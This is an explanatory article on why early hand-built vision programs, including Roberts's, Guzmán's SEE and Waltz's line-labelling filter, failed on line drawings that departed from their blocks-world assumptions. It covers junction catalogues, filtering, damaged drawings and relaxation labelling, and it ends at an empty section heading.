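# Why early hand-built vision programs failed outside the world they assumed

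## What were these programs, and what did they need to be told?

Hand-built symbolic vision programs, most of them written between the early 1960s and the late 1980s, described a picture in symbols such as "line", "corner", "block" or "letter". They interpreted those symbols using rules and shape descriptions that researchers wrote by hand after thinking about how blocks or letters look in pictures. Most vision systems today get such knowledge from training on examples instead. The hand-built programs worked on pictures that fitted the researchers' assumptions but often failed on others.

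### From brightness values to lines

A camera connected to a computer produces an array of numbers, each giving the brightness at one point of the image. Where a dark table meets a pale block, part of one row might be 21, 20, 22, 21, 164, 168, 166. The array doesn't mark where the block starts, so a program can only detect the jump from 21 to 164. Researchers call a place where brightness changes sharply an edge.

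The word "edge" is awkward because it can mean a jump in brightness or an edge of a block, and the two do not always coincide. A shadow makes a jump in brightness where no block has an edge, and two equally lit faces of a cube can meet with hardly any jump. In *Lecture 7* of an MIT course, Winston distinguished the two by using "edges" and "vertices" for the world and "lines" and "junctions" for the drawing. A junction is a point where lines meet, and it is named for its shape. Two lines make an L. Three lines make a fork if they spread around a point like the letter Y, or an arrow if two of them lie like barbs on either side of the third. In a T, one line stops against the side of another.

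Most researchers divided the work into two stages. A line finder turned the array into a line drawing, and a separate program interpreted the drawing. Guzman-Arenas (1968), in *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, illustrated one way to find the lines. The method covers the picture with squares, discards every square of even brightness, cuts the others into four, and repeats until the small remaining squares trace the outlines. Line finding was hard enough to be a research subject of its own. Griffith (1970), in *Computer Recognition of Prismatic Solids*, studied how to find the real straight edges of blocks when brightness drifts across a face, edges blur and the signal is noisy. He also wrote programs that proposed lines the first search had missed and tested for them.

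The division had practical advantages. A drawing of a few blocks contains dozens of lines, while the array contains thousands of numbers, and a researcher could test the second stage on hand-made drawings without waiting for a good line finder. The division was still being taught when Howe (1987) wrote *AI2 Vision Notes*, Edinburgh teaching material that gave a symbolic description, such as a line drawing of flat-faced objects, as the starting point of scene analysis. The drawback was that the interpreting program depended on whatever the line finder supplied.

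Bottom-up processing runs from brightness to lines to objects. *Vision Theory*, a Stanford draft chapter from 1974, also calls it "data driven". Top-down processing uses a guess about the object to interpret the details. Suppose a drawing looks like a cube with one line missing. A program that guesses "cube" can calculate where the line should be and check the image for a faint highlight there. Guzman-Arenas proposed such a step but had not finished it, and he remarked that searching the whole picture for such faint details would have been "hopelessly expensive".

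### The blocks world

Much of this research used scenes of flat-faced blocks on a table, which became known as the blocks world. Computers were small and slow, and blocks are simple to represent because a straight edge appears in a picture as a straight line and the positions of a few corners fix the whole shape. Winston recalled that researchers decided to begin with simple things, "like children's blocks".

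Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, gave a more ambitious reason for assuming a world of flat surfaces. He granted that the assumption "obviously does not hold", but defended such a world as the simplest one that keeps all the essential parts of the problem, including how a camera forms a picture, lighting, how one object supports another, and occlusion, where one object hides part of another. Once researchers could handle these together for blocks, they could move on to "the fuzzy world of teddy bears". The argument depends on his list being complete. If teddy bears are hard for reasons that blocks do not share, such as fur and soft outlines that give no clean lines, a program could handle every item on the list and be no closer to seeing one.

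### Roberts: three shapes and a camera

Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the first influential program, described in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). It aimed to recover solid objects from a photograph, and Mackworth later explained the method step by step. One part of the program reduced the photograph to a line drawing, and a second part interpreted the drawing. The second part contained descriptions of three solids: a cube, a right-angled wedge and a hexagonal prism. It could stretch each solid along its axes, rotate it and move it, and it treated anything more complicated as several of these solids joined face to face.

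A matrix R maps the corners of a stored model to the corners of the real object, and a matrix P projects the object onto the camera's picture, so H = RP maps the model to the picture. Roberts knew P in advance, so once the program had found H, it could compute R = HP⁻¹, which gives the object's shape and position except for its distance from the camera. To find the distance, the program assumed that the object's most downward-facing surface lay on the ground.

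To find H, the program had to choose a model and decide which of its corners matched which points in the drawing. There were too many possibilities to try them all. Roberts noticed that stretching or turning a solid does not change which faces adjoin which, so the program looked for a part of the drawing whose arrangement suggested a model. It looked first for a junction surrounded by three convex polygons of three, four or six sides, the shapes of the models' faces. If it found none, it tried progressively weaker clues, down to a single point with three lines. It then took a model with the same arrangement, calculated H from at least four matched points, and rejected the model if the fit was poor. When a model fitted, the program removed that part from the drawing and began again on the rest.

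Mackworth saw in Roberts's program a lasting pattern for perception: find a cue, form a hypothesis, test it, and draw the consequences. This pattern combines bottom-up and top-down processing, and it is close to the slogan "Perception is controlled hallucination", which Sloman (2001) recorded in a tribute to Max Clowes, the British pioneer of the field who used it. Roberts's program relied on strong assumptions to constrain its hypotheses. Every object had to be built from the three solids and had to rest on the ground or on something that did, and the drawing had to be complete. Mackworth judged from later work on line finding that procedures as simple as Roberts's could not usually produce the complete drawing that Roberts's second program required.

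### Guzmán: rules about corners

Adolfo Guzmán dropped the stored solids in his 1968 thesis. His program SEE took a line drawing already divided into regions and grouped the regions into bodies, using hand-specified rules about junctions. Under one rule, three lines meeting in a fork counted as evidence that the three regions around the point were faces of one body.

The rule is right for the near corner of a cube but wrong for a slab lying flat with two others standing on it and meeting at a right angle. Seen from above and in front, the inner corner also makes a fork, but the three surfaces belong to three different objects. Winston explained why the rule works as often as it does. Corners where three faces meet usually appear in a drawing as a fork or an arrow, so anyone who finds a fork may guess it came from such a corner. This is reasoning from an effect to its probable cause, and its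 reliability depends on what else in the scene could have produced the same effect.

SEE used its rules to collect evidence that regions belonged to the same body, and Guzman-Arenas called each piece of evidence a link. A fork could add three links, one between each pair of regions, and an arrow added one between the regions on either side of its shaft. Where a block in front interrupted the edges of a block behind, a pair of matching T's added two links between the separated pieces. Other rules cancelled links when neighbouring junctions gave evidence against them. The program merged regions joined by at least two strong links, so a single misplaced link was not usually enough to join two bodies. It then repeated the test on the merged groups and applied some weaker rules to the regions left over.

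Guzman-Arenas drew some of the scenes freehand and measured their coordinates. For the others, he photographed pine blocks, painted black with white edges, on a black table under diffuse light that removed the shadows. He used high-contrast film, slightly underexposed so that only the lines showed, and retouched unclear lines with white ink. He and his helpers then laid a transparent millimetre grid over each print and read off the coordinates by eye. They usually also listed which regions were background, though he wrote a separate program that could attempt this. No scene in the thesis came from an automatic line finder, and he wrote that further progress depended on "genuine test data, instead of the faked data used in the experiments".

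SEE's linking rules mention only lines, but they contained an assumption its author had not noticed, that bodies are convex, meaning without notches or hollows. Guzman-Arenas stated that bodies only had to be straight-edged. Mackworth worked out what each type of junction can depict if every body is convex, and recovered the rules almost exactly. The rules succeed in such a world because a fork or an arrow has only one possible meaning there. The same assumption explains why SEE tended to report a hole in an object as a separate object.

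### Brittleness

A brittle system performs well as long as its input meets its assumptions, but its performance drops sharply when the input departs from them even slightly. Many program errors, by contrast, are in proportion to their cause. If a corner in one of Roberts's drawings was slightly out of place, the fitting procedure would return a block slightly out of place.

Mackworth read the published account of Roberts's program closely, without running the program, and found that it would have failed on a drawing of a wedge sitting on top of a rectangular block. The program had stored models of both shapes, but it looked only for groups of lines around a single junction. In this drawing, every promising group led it to try a model that did not fit, and the one set of lines that would have led to the right answer was not grouped around a single junction. The program would therefore have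 returned no answer, not even a rough one. In Guzman-Arenas's own tests, SEE divided one arrangement of blocks correctly but missed one of the cubes in the middle after he added another block at the right.

The extra block doesn't make the scene any harder for a person to interpret. SEE's output also gives no warning of a mistake, because a wrong list of bodies has the same form as a right one. Mackworth noted that the program would even divide a drawing into bodies when the drawing could not depict any flat-faced solid. But SEE could tolerate some disturbances. Guzman-Arenas found that small shifts in the position of a corner left many types of junction unchanged. A program is brittle with respect to particular assumptions, so to predict a failure, one has to know which assumption a picture violates.

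Each exception could be handled by writing another rule, and SEE grew in this way. Mackworth took the almost continuous need for new rules as a sign of a basic flaw in the design, which drew conclusions about whole bodies directly from the local shape of lines without working out what each line depicted.

### What came after

Others had doubts about SEE much earlier. Winston repeated a story, without vouching for it, that at the thesis defence Guzmán's supervisor, Marvin Minsky, wanted to make him a professor, while the mathematician David Huffman called the work ad hoc and wanted it rejected. In 1971 Huffman in the United States and Clowes at the University of Sussex independently published a method that labels each line with the kind of edge it depicts. David Waltz's 1972 thesis, better known from a 1975 book chapter, extended the labels to shadows and cracks and added a fast way to filter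 out impossible combinations. In the mid-1970s Aaron Sloman's group at Sussex built POPEYE, a program that read words in pictures spoiled by stray and missing dots. From the late 1970s through the 1980s, other groups turned from blocks and letters to photographs of real places, and encoded much more knowledge to interpret them.

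## How did Waltz's filtering work, and what did it take for granted?

Unlike SEE, Huffman and Clowes's labelling method accepts an interpretation only if every junction could occur in a picture of solid objects. Waltz (1972) showed in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* how to apply that test quickly, even with thousands of possible labellings.

### Labels and the junction catalogue

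Winston taught the method in Huffman's version, which gives each line one of four labels. A plus sign marks a convex edge, such as the edge of a box nearest the viewer. A minus sign marks a concave edge, such as the line where a wall meets the floor. An arrow marks a boundary, where the surface on one side of the line hides what is on the other. The nearer surface is always to the right of the arrow's direction, so the two possible directions count as two labels.

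To keep the problem small, Huffman considered only scenes in which exactly three faces met at every corner and there were no shadows or cracks. He also assumed a general viewpoint, in which a small movement of the viewer would not change the type of any junction. A cube seen so squarely that one of its corners looks like a T breaks this assumption, because a small movement turns the T into a fork or an arrow.

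With four labels to choose from, an L has 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable labellings, and a junction of three lines has 64. Very few of these can occur in Huffman's world:

| Junction | Conceivable | Possible | The possible labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 6 | Two boundaries, with the nearer surface inside the angle or outside it; a boundary and a convex line (two ways round); a boundary and a concave line (two ways round) |
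| Fork | 64 | 5 | Three convex lines; three concave lines; one concave line and two boundaries (three positions) |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 | Convex shaft with boundary barbs; convex shaft with concave barbs; concave shaft with convex barbs |
| T | 64 | 4 | The crossbar is the boundary of a nearer surface; the stem can have any of the four labels |

Winston derived the catalogue by imagining three planes that cross at a point and cut the space around it into eight parts, or octants. Solid material fills some of the octants, and the viewer looks at the corner from one of the empty ones. Corners with exactly three faces have one, three, five or seven solid octants.

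One solid octant makes the outer corner of a cube. Depending on where the viewer stands, it appears as a fork with three convex lines, an arrow with a convex shaft and boundary barbs, or an L with two boundaries. Seven solid octants make a corner like the inside corner of a room, which can be viewed from only one place and appears as a fork with three concave lines. Five solid octants make the foot of a block fused to the table under it, which gives one arrow and two L's. Three make the corner at the top of a square notch cut into a block, which gives one arrow, three forks and three L's. These corners give fourteen labellings. The other four of the eighteen are T's, which come from one object hiding part of another and don't involve a corner.

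The same geometry explains why some labellings are absent. For example, an L with two convex lines would need visible faces on both sides of both lines. All three faces of the corner would then be visible, and so would the third edge, but an L has only two lines.

### One cube

The usual drawing of a cube has nine lines and seven junctions. A fork in the middle is connected to three arrows on the outline, which alternate with three L's. If every line could take any of the four labels, there would be 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to label the drawing, but the catalogue allows only four of them.

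The three lines of the fork are also the shafts of the three arrows. No arrow in the catalogue has a boundary as its shaft, so the fork's lines must be all convex or all concave. If they were concave, all the barbs would be convex and every L would have two convex lines, which is impossible. The fork's lines are therefore convex, and each arrow has either two boundary barbs or two concave barbs. Any two arrows share an L, and no L can have two concave lines, so at most one arrow can have concave barbs. That leaves four labellings, one with no concave barbs and three with concave barbs on a single arrow.

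When all six outer lines are boundaries, the drawing depicts a cube hanging in space. When the two bottom lines are concave, the cube rests on a table. In the other two labellings, the cube is stuck to a wall behind it, on the left or on the right. All four labellings describe the same visible part of the cube and differ only in what it touches. Nothing in the drawing shows which is right, so a program that returns all four is correct.

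Labelling can also rule out drawings. If a drawing has no consistent labelling, no solid in Huffman's world could produce it. Winston warned that a drawing can have a consistent labelling and still depict nothing that anyone could build. He also showed drawings of ordinary objects that have no consistent labelling, because four faces meet at one of their corners and Huffman's catalogue does not cover such corners.

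### Waltz's labels

Real blocks cast shadows, and blocks that touch have cracks between them. Waltz added one label for cracks and two for shadow edges, since the shadow can fall on either side of the line. This brought the total to seven, so an L junction had 49 conceivable labellings, of which 9 could occur.

He then divided the labels more finely. The new labels distinguished concave edges that belong to a single object from those where separate objects touch. They also showed whether the region on each side of a line was lit, in a shadow cast by something else, or self-shadowed, Waltz's term for facing away from the light. These distinctions produced 57 line labels, and a further set for lines that border the table brought the number to 81.

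The catalogue of junction labellings also grew. It had 505 entries before Waltz added lighting, and 3,256 once he included lighting and counted separately the different orders in which the same labels can go round a junction. The stored lists took up about 14,000 words of computer memory, while the rest of the labelling program needed about 4,000.

A catalogue this large seemed likely to fail. Mark Dowson, who worked with Waltz at MIT, had already tried a smaller set of labels for shadows and cracks in a program called VIRGIN. It used tree search, which picks a labelling for one junction, then a compatible one for the next, and goes back to try another whenever it gets stuck. Sloman (1981) explained in *An Introduction to Waltz Filtering and Constraint Propagation* that the time for such a search typically grew exponentially with the number of lines and junctions. Waltz reported that VIRGIN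 needed huge amounts of memory for even the simplest scenes. It also produced many complete labellings for each scene, most of which differed in only one or two lines.

Waltz therefore decided to delete as many labellings as he could before any search began. Winston, who shared an office with him, instead remembers Waltz starting his own search program and watching the computer's lights to see whether it had crashed. In his thesis, which was written closer to the events, Waltz attributes the failed search to Dowson and says that he had expected to need a search himself but wrote the filter first.

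### How the filter worked

The filter relies on the fact that a line depicts the same kind of edge along its whole length, so the junctions at its two ends must give it the same label. If a labelling of one junction makes the line convex, and no labelling of the junction at the other end does, the first labelling cannot be part of any interpretation of the drawing. The program can delete it without considering the rest of the picture. It proceeds as follows:

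1. It classifies each junction by the number and arrangement of its lines, and fetches every labelling that the catalogue lists for that type.
2. It deletes labellings that conflict with simple local evidence. If one region is darker than its neighbour, for example, a shadow edge between them can only have its shadow on the darker side.
3. It takes one junction and deletes every labelling that has no match at a neighbour it has already dealt with.
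4. It checks the same lines in the other direction, and deletes the neighbours' labellings that have no match in the new junction's list.
5. Whenever a junction loses a labelling, the program checks that junction's neighbours again. The deletions spread outwards until a check removes nothing.
6. It moves to the next junction and repeats steps 3 to 5.

In a small example that Waltz worked by hand, three neighbouring junctions began with 10, 5 and 7 labellings and ended with 3, 2 and 2. He showed that the result does not depend on where the program starts, and that the process must end. Each step removes at least one labelling, so a drawing with N junctions and up to M labellings each needs at most N × M steps.

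The order in which junctions are labelled does affect the speed. Waltz's program began with the outline of the whole group of objects, where a junction typically had about a tenth as many possible labellings as one in the interior. Deletions seldom spread beyond a single object and its shadow, because one object usually meets another at a T, and the label on the stem of a T usually doesn't restrict the labels on its crossbar. Waltz found that the running time was roughly proportional to the number of lines.

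The cube shows what filtering can do and where it stops. With Huffman's four labels, the fork starts with five labellings, each arrow with three and each L with six. The fork's lines are the arrows' shafts, which can't be boundaries, so the fork loses its three labellings that contain boundaries. Where an arrow's barb is a boundary, the nearer surface must be inside the L's angle. This eliminates the three L labellings that put it outside, which are the two that combine a convex line with a boundary and one of the two that have only boundaries. No remaining L labelling has a convex line, so the arrows can't have convex barbs. The arrows then have no labelling with a concave shaft, so the fork can't have three concave lines.

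At this point the fork has one labelling left, each arrow has two and each L has three. The filter can delete nothing more, although each of the six outer lines could still be either a boundary or a concave edge. Of the 64 combinations of those choices, only four are consistent. The filter can't rule out the rest because it compares just two junctions at a time. It keeps the labelling with concave barbs for each arrow, even though two arrows can't have concave barbs together. A short search through the remaining labellings would find the four consistent ones.

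### Why more labels made the problem easier

Adding labels would make a drawing more ambiguous if every new distinction could combine freely with every other. But most of the new combinations are physically impossible, so although the number of conceivable labellings of a junction rises steeply, the possible ones become a much smaller share of the total.

When a block sits on a table with light coming from one side, four lines can meet at a bottom corner of the block. Two are concave edges between the block and the table, one is a convex edge running up between two faces of the block, and one is the edge of the block's shadow running across the table. Four regions meet there too: the lit part of the table, the shadowed part, and the two faces of the block. Each region could be lit, in a cast shadow or self-shadowed, so there are 3⁴ = 81 conceivable combinations.

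Waltz's rules allow only one combination of lighting for the four regions around this junction. The shadow edge separates lit table from table in a cast shadow. If the surface on one side of a concave edge is lit, the surface on the other side must be lit too, so the face next to the lit table is lit and the face next to the shadowed table is not. A convex edge can't separate a lit face from one in a cast shadow, so the unlit face must be self-shadowed. The labelling of every other junction around those regions must match this lighting. Of the 505 labellings in the catalogue, 268 allow only one combination of lighting.

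The finer labels also make accidental matches rarer. Under the old scheme, two junctions at the ends of a line might both allow it to be concave, and the filter would keep both labellings. Waltz's scheme had twenty kinds of concave edge, so both junctions had to allow the same kind. The effect was especially large around the outline of the scene, where only 3 of the 7 original labels could appear, compared with 7 of the 57 later ones. If the two outline lines at a junction had random labels, the chance that both would be permitted fell from about 18 per cent to less than 2.

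Waltz compared the two label sets on a simple drawing. With the set of seven labels, the filter left some labellings that did not belong to any complete interpretation. With the larger set, it left only labellings that a full tree search would also have kept, and this held in every drawing he tried. He recognised that he had not proved this would hold in general. The procedure does not guarantee that labellings which agree in pairs will fit together across the whole picture.

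Waltz had spent a long time trying to reduce the labels to a small set of essential ones, and gave up only because he could not find a way to do it. He advised later researchers that "one should not be afraid of semi-infinities".

### What the program achieved

In the first few scenes Waltz tried, the filter alone found a single label for every line, which amazed him. In much more complicated scenes, usually only a few lines remained uncertain, and he could not decide about some of those himself. The program used the connections between lines, the relative brightness of the regions, and the knowledge of which region was the table. It ignored the lengths of lines and used their directions only to classify junctions. Waltz presented his results through example drawings, including some that gave the program trouble, rather than as a success rate on a fixed set of tests.

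Many of the remaining ambiguities came from missing information. The program had no information about gravity or which way was up. Without shadows, it could not determine whether a block was standing on the table, sticking to a wall or resting on a smaller block out of sight. A mostly hidden region could be a shadow or a dark object. Waltz checked some of the stranger interpretations by drawing other scenes whose lines connected in the same way. The strange labellings looked natural in those scenes, so the program was correct to keep them.

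When Waltz needed a single answer, he added rules of thumb that preferred fewer objects and favoured shadows over objects. He regarded these rules as a poor substitute for knowledge and noted that they would sometimes reject the correct interpretation. The filter itself only removed interpretations that its catalogue ruled out, and never selected the most probable one. SEE, by contrast, had settled conflicts by weighing evidence.

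### What it took for granted

Deleting impossible labellings is safe only if the correct labelling is in the list to begin with. If it is missing, the wrong labellings in the list can delete correct ones at neighbouring junctions. The program's assumptions are the conditions that keep the correct labelling in the list:

- The drawing contains a line for every visible edge, and the lines meet wherever the edges meet.
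- The program classifies every junction correctly. An arrow has an angle greater than 180 degrees, a T has one of exactly 180 degrees and a fork has neither, so a small error in the position of a line can change the type.
- All surfaces are flat. Waltz expected no particular problem with cylinders and cones, but his program did not handle them.
- Every corner is of a kind in the catalogue. Most of these are corners where three planes meet, though Waltz added common exceptions, such as those that occur when one block leans on another.
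- The viewpoint is general, apart from certain coincidences that he added to the catalogue.
- There is one light source, and it is above the table.
- The objects stand on a horizontal table that has no holes and fills the rest of the picture. Table surrounds the whole group of objects.

In his main tests, Waltz also specified which region was the table and gave the program the relative brightness of the regions. The program worked nearly as well without this information, only more slowly. The conditions on lines and corners mattered much more. Waltz thought his catalogue was sufficient for most scenes a person would build from flat-faced objects, unless the builder was trying to confuse the program.

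### What Waltz did about bad drawings

Waltz called the assumption of perfect drawings "rather unrealistic" for a program that had to accept data from a real line finder, and he spent a chapter of his thesis on the problem. The line finder his group used tended to miss short lines and sometimes treated two lines as a single straight one. His general remedy was to add the faulty junctions to the catalogue, marked as less likely than the normal ones.

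Waltz gave the most attention to accidental alignments. In a picture, the edge of a distant block can end exactly at the corner of a nearer one, which gives the corner an extra line. A shadow can also fall exactly across a corner. Waltz included many common cases of both kinds, but he found too many possibilities to list when the edge of a near object passes in front of a corner behind it. This often produces a K, a junction where two lines meet a straight line at the same point and on the same side. Hidden arrows alone could produce 654 labellings of a K.

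For these junctions the program altered the drawing. It left the K's until last and first tried to label each one as an ordinary K. If that failed, it redrew the junction as it would look if the viewer had moved slightly and an L had come into view from behind the edge. If that failed too, it tried the same change with an arrow. It treated the K as two separate T's only as a last resort, as if the viewer had moved the other way and the near edge had covered the corner. The program accepted the first set of changes that gave a complete labelling, so Waltz could not guarantee that it would find the correct one.

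His treatment of missing lines was much more limited. Waltz added to his catalogue the L junctions that remain when a fork with three convex lines loses one. He required the missing line to be inside the scene's outline, and he assumed that all surfaces reflected light about equally. The program could then label some drawings that it would otherwise have rejected. Listing every junction that could have lost a line would have made the catalogue unmanageable. Even when the program detected a missing line, it could not always determine where the line belonged. In one of Waltz's examples, the line could run from the same junction to any of three others, depending on lengths and directions that the program ignored. He wrote that he had not treated missing lines completely enough "to say much about them".

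The program also had a general way to continue after a failure. If adding a junction left some line with no possible label, the program treated the new junction as the faulty one. It undid the deletions that the junction had caused, marked it as impossible to label, and continued without using it to restrict its neighbours. This worked if the faulty junction came late in the order. If it came early, the program accepted one of the normal labellings for it and later treated a good junction as faulty. Waltz acknowledged that the labelling of the whole scene would then be wrong.

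He considered it even worse that a program could interpret a faulty drawing as though the data were perfect. Every line would still have at least one label, so nothing would show that the program should look for another interpretation.

Sloman's students could produce the opposite result with a simpler filter that had none of Waltz's repairs. If they removed some information about one junction, or left the end of a line unconnected, the filter's deletions could spread until other junctions had no labellings left. Sloman reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, called this "gangrene". Hinton proposed to prevent it by letting an interpretation break some rules, with a penalty for doing so.

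## What happens when a line is missing or misplaced?

A line finder can miss one of the three inner lines of the cube if the faces on either side of it are equally bright. Most people would still see a cube, but a program that uses Huffman's catalogue would find no interpretation.

### The damaged cube

Losing the line turns the fork in the middle and the arrow at the line's outer end into L's. The drawing now has eight lines, which meet at two arrows and five L's. Both lines of the middle L are shafts of arrows, and a shaft can only be convex or concave. But every L in the catalogue has at least one boundary line, so the middle L cannot be labelled.

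The filter starts with six labellings for the middle L. One arrow eliminates the four that make its shaft a boundary, and the other eliminates the remaining two.

A junction with an empty list can't match anything, so its neighbours then lose their labellings too. Both arrows lose all of theirs, then the three L's next to them do, and finally the last L on the outline does. The filter deletes all 36 labellings that the catalogue supplied for the seven junctions.

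In a larger scene the deletions can also spread from one object to another, even through the T-junctions that usually stop them. Hinton called this spread "gangrene". Every labelling of a T-junction needs a label for the stem, so if the junction at the other end of the stem has no labellings left, the T-junction loses all of its own, and the junctions along its crossbar lose theirs too. The deletions stop only where no line connects one part of the drawing to the next.

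Losing more lines does not always make the result look worse. The program rejects the drawing of the cube that lacks one line. If the line finder misses two inner lines, the third has a loose end, which is not in the catalogue. If it misses all three, only a six-sided outline remains, and the filter accepts it. Every line can be a boundary with the nearer surface inside, so the program can misinterpret the cube as a single flat face with six sides and give no sign of an error.

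A misplaced line can be just as harmful. When the camera is almost level with the cube, the bottom edges of the two side faces form nearly a straight line in the picture. A small error at the corner where they meet can turn the arrow there into a T. The crossbar of a T must be the edge of a nearer surface, and that surface must lie on the side away from the stem. Here that side is the table, so the table would have to be in front of the cube. The labels on the neighbouring L's then force both of the other arrows to have convex barbs. Those two arrows share an L, which can't have two convex lines, so the cube again has no interpretation.

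### What real line finders produced

In the autumn of 1970, Winston, Freuder and Horn at MIT built the "copy demo", a system that looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy of it from spare parts. *The Binford-Horn LINE-FINDER* (Horn, 1971) describes the program that supplied the system's drawings. Binford's half scanned the image and followed several lines at once, producing lists of points where the brightness changed. Horn's half turned these lists into a drawing.

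Where several lines ended close together, Horn's program placed a junction at the point that best fitted all of them. It extended lines that stopped just short of another line, merged junctions that were very close together, and discarded any line it still couldn't attach to anything. Each step used a tolerance for what counted as close. A loose tolerance could cause the program to join two unrelated corners, and a strict one could cause it to discard a real edge.

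The program had processed more than a hundred scenes, and Horn considered its drawings of simple ones excellent. In more complicated scenes, lines were missing or incomplete, usually because adjacent faces had too little contrast. Shadows, smudges and noise sometimes added lines. Occasionally the program combined two unrelated corners and garbled part of the drawing. A more sensitive threshold would have found more faint edges but also more smudges. Horn chose a setting that would miss lines rather than add them, because the interpreting programs of the time handled missing lines better than extra ones. That setting could be disastrous for a filter that uses Huffman's catalogue without repairs, as the damaged cube shows.

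Horn did not report how many errors the program made per scene, but even a low rate would leave many drawings with at least one error. If a line finder had a 99 per cent chance of getting each line right, and its errors were independent, it would produce a perfect drawing of a 50-line scene about 60 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance per line, the figure would fall to about 8 per cent.

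He also pointed out that a program can gather evidence for a line along its whole length, but a corner has no length, so the program has to infer its position from the lines that meet there. Waltz filtering depends on the types of the junctions, which the program measures less directly than the lines.

The problem persisted after the copy demo. In 1987, Jitendra Malik, who extended line labelling to curved objects, remarked that edge detectors still missed some lines and added spurious ones.

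### Getting a better drawing

One response was to vary the lighting. Shirai and Tsuji (1971), in *Extraction of the Line Drawings of 3-Dimensional Objects by Sequential Illumination*, lit the blocks from several directions in turn and made a separate drawing each time. Two faces that look equally bright under one lamp will usually differ under another, so combining two drawings with OR, which keeps lines found in either, recovers faint edges. Shadows move when the lamp moves, so combining the drawings with AND, which keeps only lines found in both, removes many of them. On scenes with many overlapping blocks, they reported better results than conventional methods gave from one picture. The method requires a still scene and lamps that the researcher controls.

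Horn thought that knowledge of blocks would improve his line finder the most. The program had no information about what a reasonable drawing of blocks looks like, and such knowledge was used only after it had finished. Yoshiaki Shirai's line finder of 1973 used knowledge of blocks while it was finding lines. It started with the outlines of the blocks against the background, where the contrast was strong, and used the lines it had already found to predict where others should be. According to VisionBib, a bibliography of computer vision, Shirai's work relied on a strong model of blocks-world scenes and extended straight edges until they met at junctions.

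A program that checks for a line where one is expected can accept weaker evidence for it. But if two faces are equally bright, there may be no evidence, and Horn warned that such programs would miss some of the same edges as his own. Checking for expected lines also made the line finder depend on the scene being made of blocks, when previously only the interpreting program had.

### Adding faults to the catalogue

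Another approach was to accept a faulty drawing and change how the program interpreted it. For example, a fork that loses a convex line looks like an L. Waltz's repair, expressed in Huffman's four labels, was to allow an L to have two convex lines.

The addition gives the middle L of the damaged cube a labelling, but allowing every L to have two convex lines would also give the undamaged cube a fifth labelling, in which the three inner lines are concave and the cube becomes a hollow corner. Waltz's condition that the missing line had to be inside the outline of the scene prevents this for a cube on its own, because the L's on the cube's outline could only have lost a line on the outside. When other objects surround the cube, those L's may no longer be on the outline of the scene, and in that case the condition doesn't rule out the fifth labelling.

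The repair also deals with only one end of the lost line. Suppose the missing line is the front upright edge of a cube standing on a table. At its lower end, the arrow has become an L whose two lines should both be labelled concave, but the catalogue has no such L. Allowing two convex lines at the middle L alone gives the damaged drawing seven labellings instead of none, but the cube standing on the table is not among them. Another catalogue entry would restore that interpretation but could create false ones elsewhere.

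Gilbert Falk's program at Stanford, which he described in a 1972 paper on imperfect line data, instead used the stored shapes and sizes of a small set of whole blocks. It grouped the lines into bodies, filled in some of the gaps, and looked for a stored block that fitted each body. It then calculated how the blocks would look in the positions it had given them, leaving out hidden edges, and compared the result with the original drawing.

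In Falk's approach, the remaining lines of the damaged cube can still fix its position, and the prediction shows which line is missing. A junction catalogue provides neither, because it contains no information about whole objects. But Falk's program, like Roberts's, could only recognise blocks it already knew, whereas Huffman's catalogue covers any solid with three faces at each corner.

### Maps with loose ends

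Mackworth tried a kind of picture in which a loose end has a meaning. In *Proceedings of First CSCSI/SCEIO National Conference* (Canadian Society for Computational Studies of Intelligence, 1976), he described a program for interpreting rough sketch maps. The user drew on an electronic tablet that recorded the pen's movements, so the program did not need a camera or a line finder. One sketch showed an island with two towns, joined by a road that crossed a river running from a mountain range to a delta. Mackworth admitted that many people had to be told what the sketch depicted before they could see it.

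A line on its own could be part of a road, a river, a bridge, a shore or a mountain. A region could be land, lake or sea. Mackworth listed common arrangements of lines, which he called primary cues, with the possible meanings of each. A line that stopped could be the source of a river, the end of a bridge or the end of a mountainside. A T could be a river reaching the coast or one road joining another. The program was to compare neighbouring cues and delete any meaning that no neighbour supported, using a general form of Waltz filtering.

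A longer list of meanings can therefore cope with irregular drawings if the irregularities are real features of the subject. It would not help with an accidental gap in a river, which the program could interpret as a source. Mackworth also wanted the partial interpretation to guide the search for further cues, so that the program could begin interpreting before it had found them all. The program was only about a third complete in July 1976. He expected the filtering to work in the first version, but he thought he would eventually have to abandon it, or modify it "beyond recognition", to study how knowledge of whole objects should direct the process.

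### Weakening labels instead of deleting them

Relaxation labelling changes the deletion step itself. Azriel Rosenfeld, Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker introduced it in 1976. Each possible label of a line has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for one line add up to 1. A label gains weight when it fits the likely labels of its neighbours and loses weight when it conflicts with them. In their best-known version, the new weight of label a is

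p′(a) = p(a)(1 + q(a)) / Σ p(b)(1 + q(b)),

where the sum runs over all the labels b that the line could have. The support q(a), which lies between −1 and 1, is an average of how well a fits each label of each neighbour, with likely labels counting for more.

Suppose a line starts with a weight of 0.5 for "convex" and 0.5 for "boundary", and the support is 0.4 for convex and −0.2 for boundary. The program multiplies each weight by one plus its support, which gives 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing both by their total of 1.1 gives new weights of about 0.64 and 0.36. The program updates every line this way, then repeats the process with the new weights.

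In the damaged cube, the arrows would support convex or concave labels for the two lines of the middle L, but the L would support a boundary label on at least one of them. The conflict would lower the support for every label there, but it would not remove all the labels from the neighbouring junctions. The labels on the rest of the cube could still strengthen one another.

The method has two main drawbacks. Someone has to choose numbers for how well each pair of labels fits together, and the answer can depend on those numbers and on the starting weights. The method can also miss an impossible drawing. When the filter empties a list, the drawing has no interpretation that the catalogue allows. Relaxation labelling keeps dividing by the total, so the weights still add up to 1 and can favour one label even when the drawing depicts nothing possible.

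Hinton applied a similar idea to whole figures in 1976. His program looked for a puppet in a picture of overlapping rectangles. A rectangle could be a trunk, a head or part of a limb, and it had to join the other parts in suitable places. The program gave each possibility a number and adjusted all the numbers together to find the best puppet overall, so one poor local match did not decide the outcome. The Sussex group's POPEYE instead used knowledge of letters and words to cope with broken pictures.

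### What it costs to allow for missing lines

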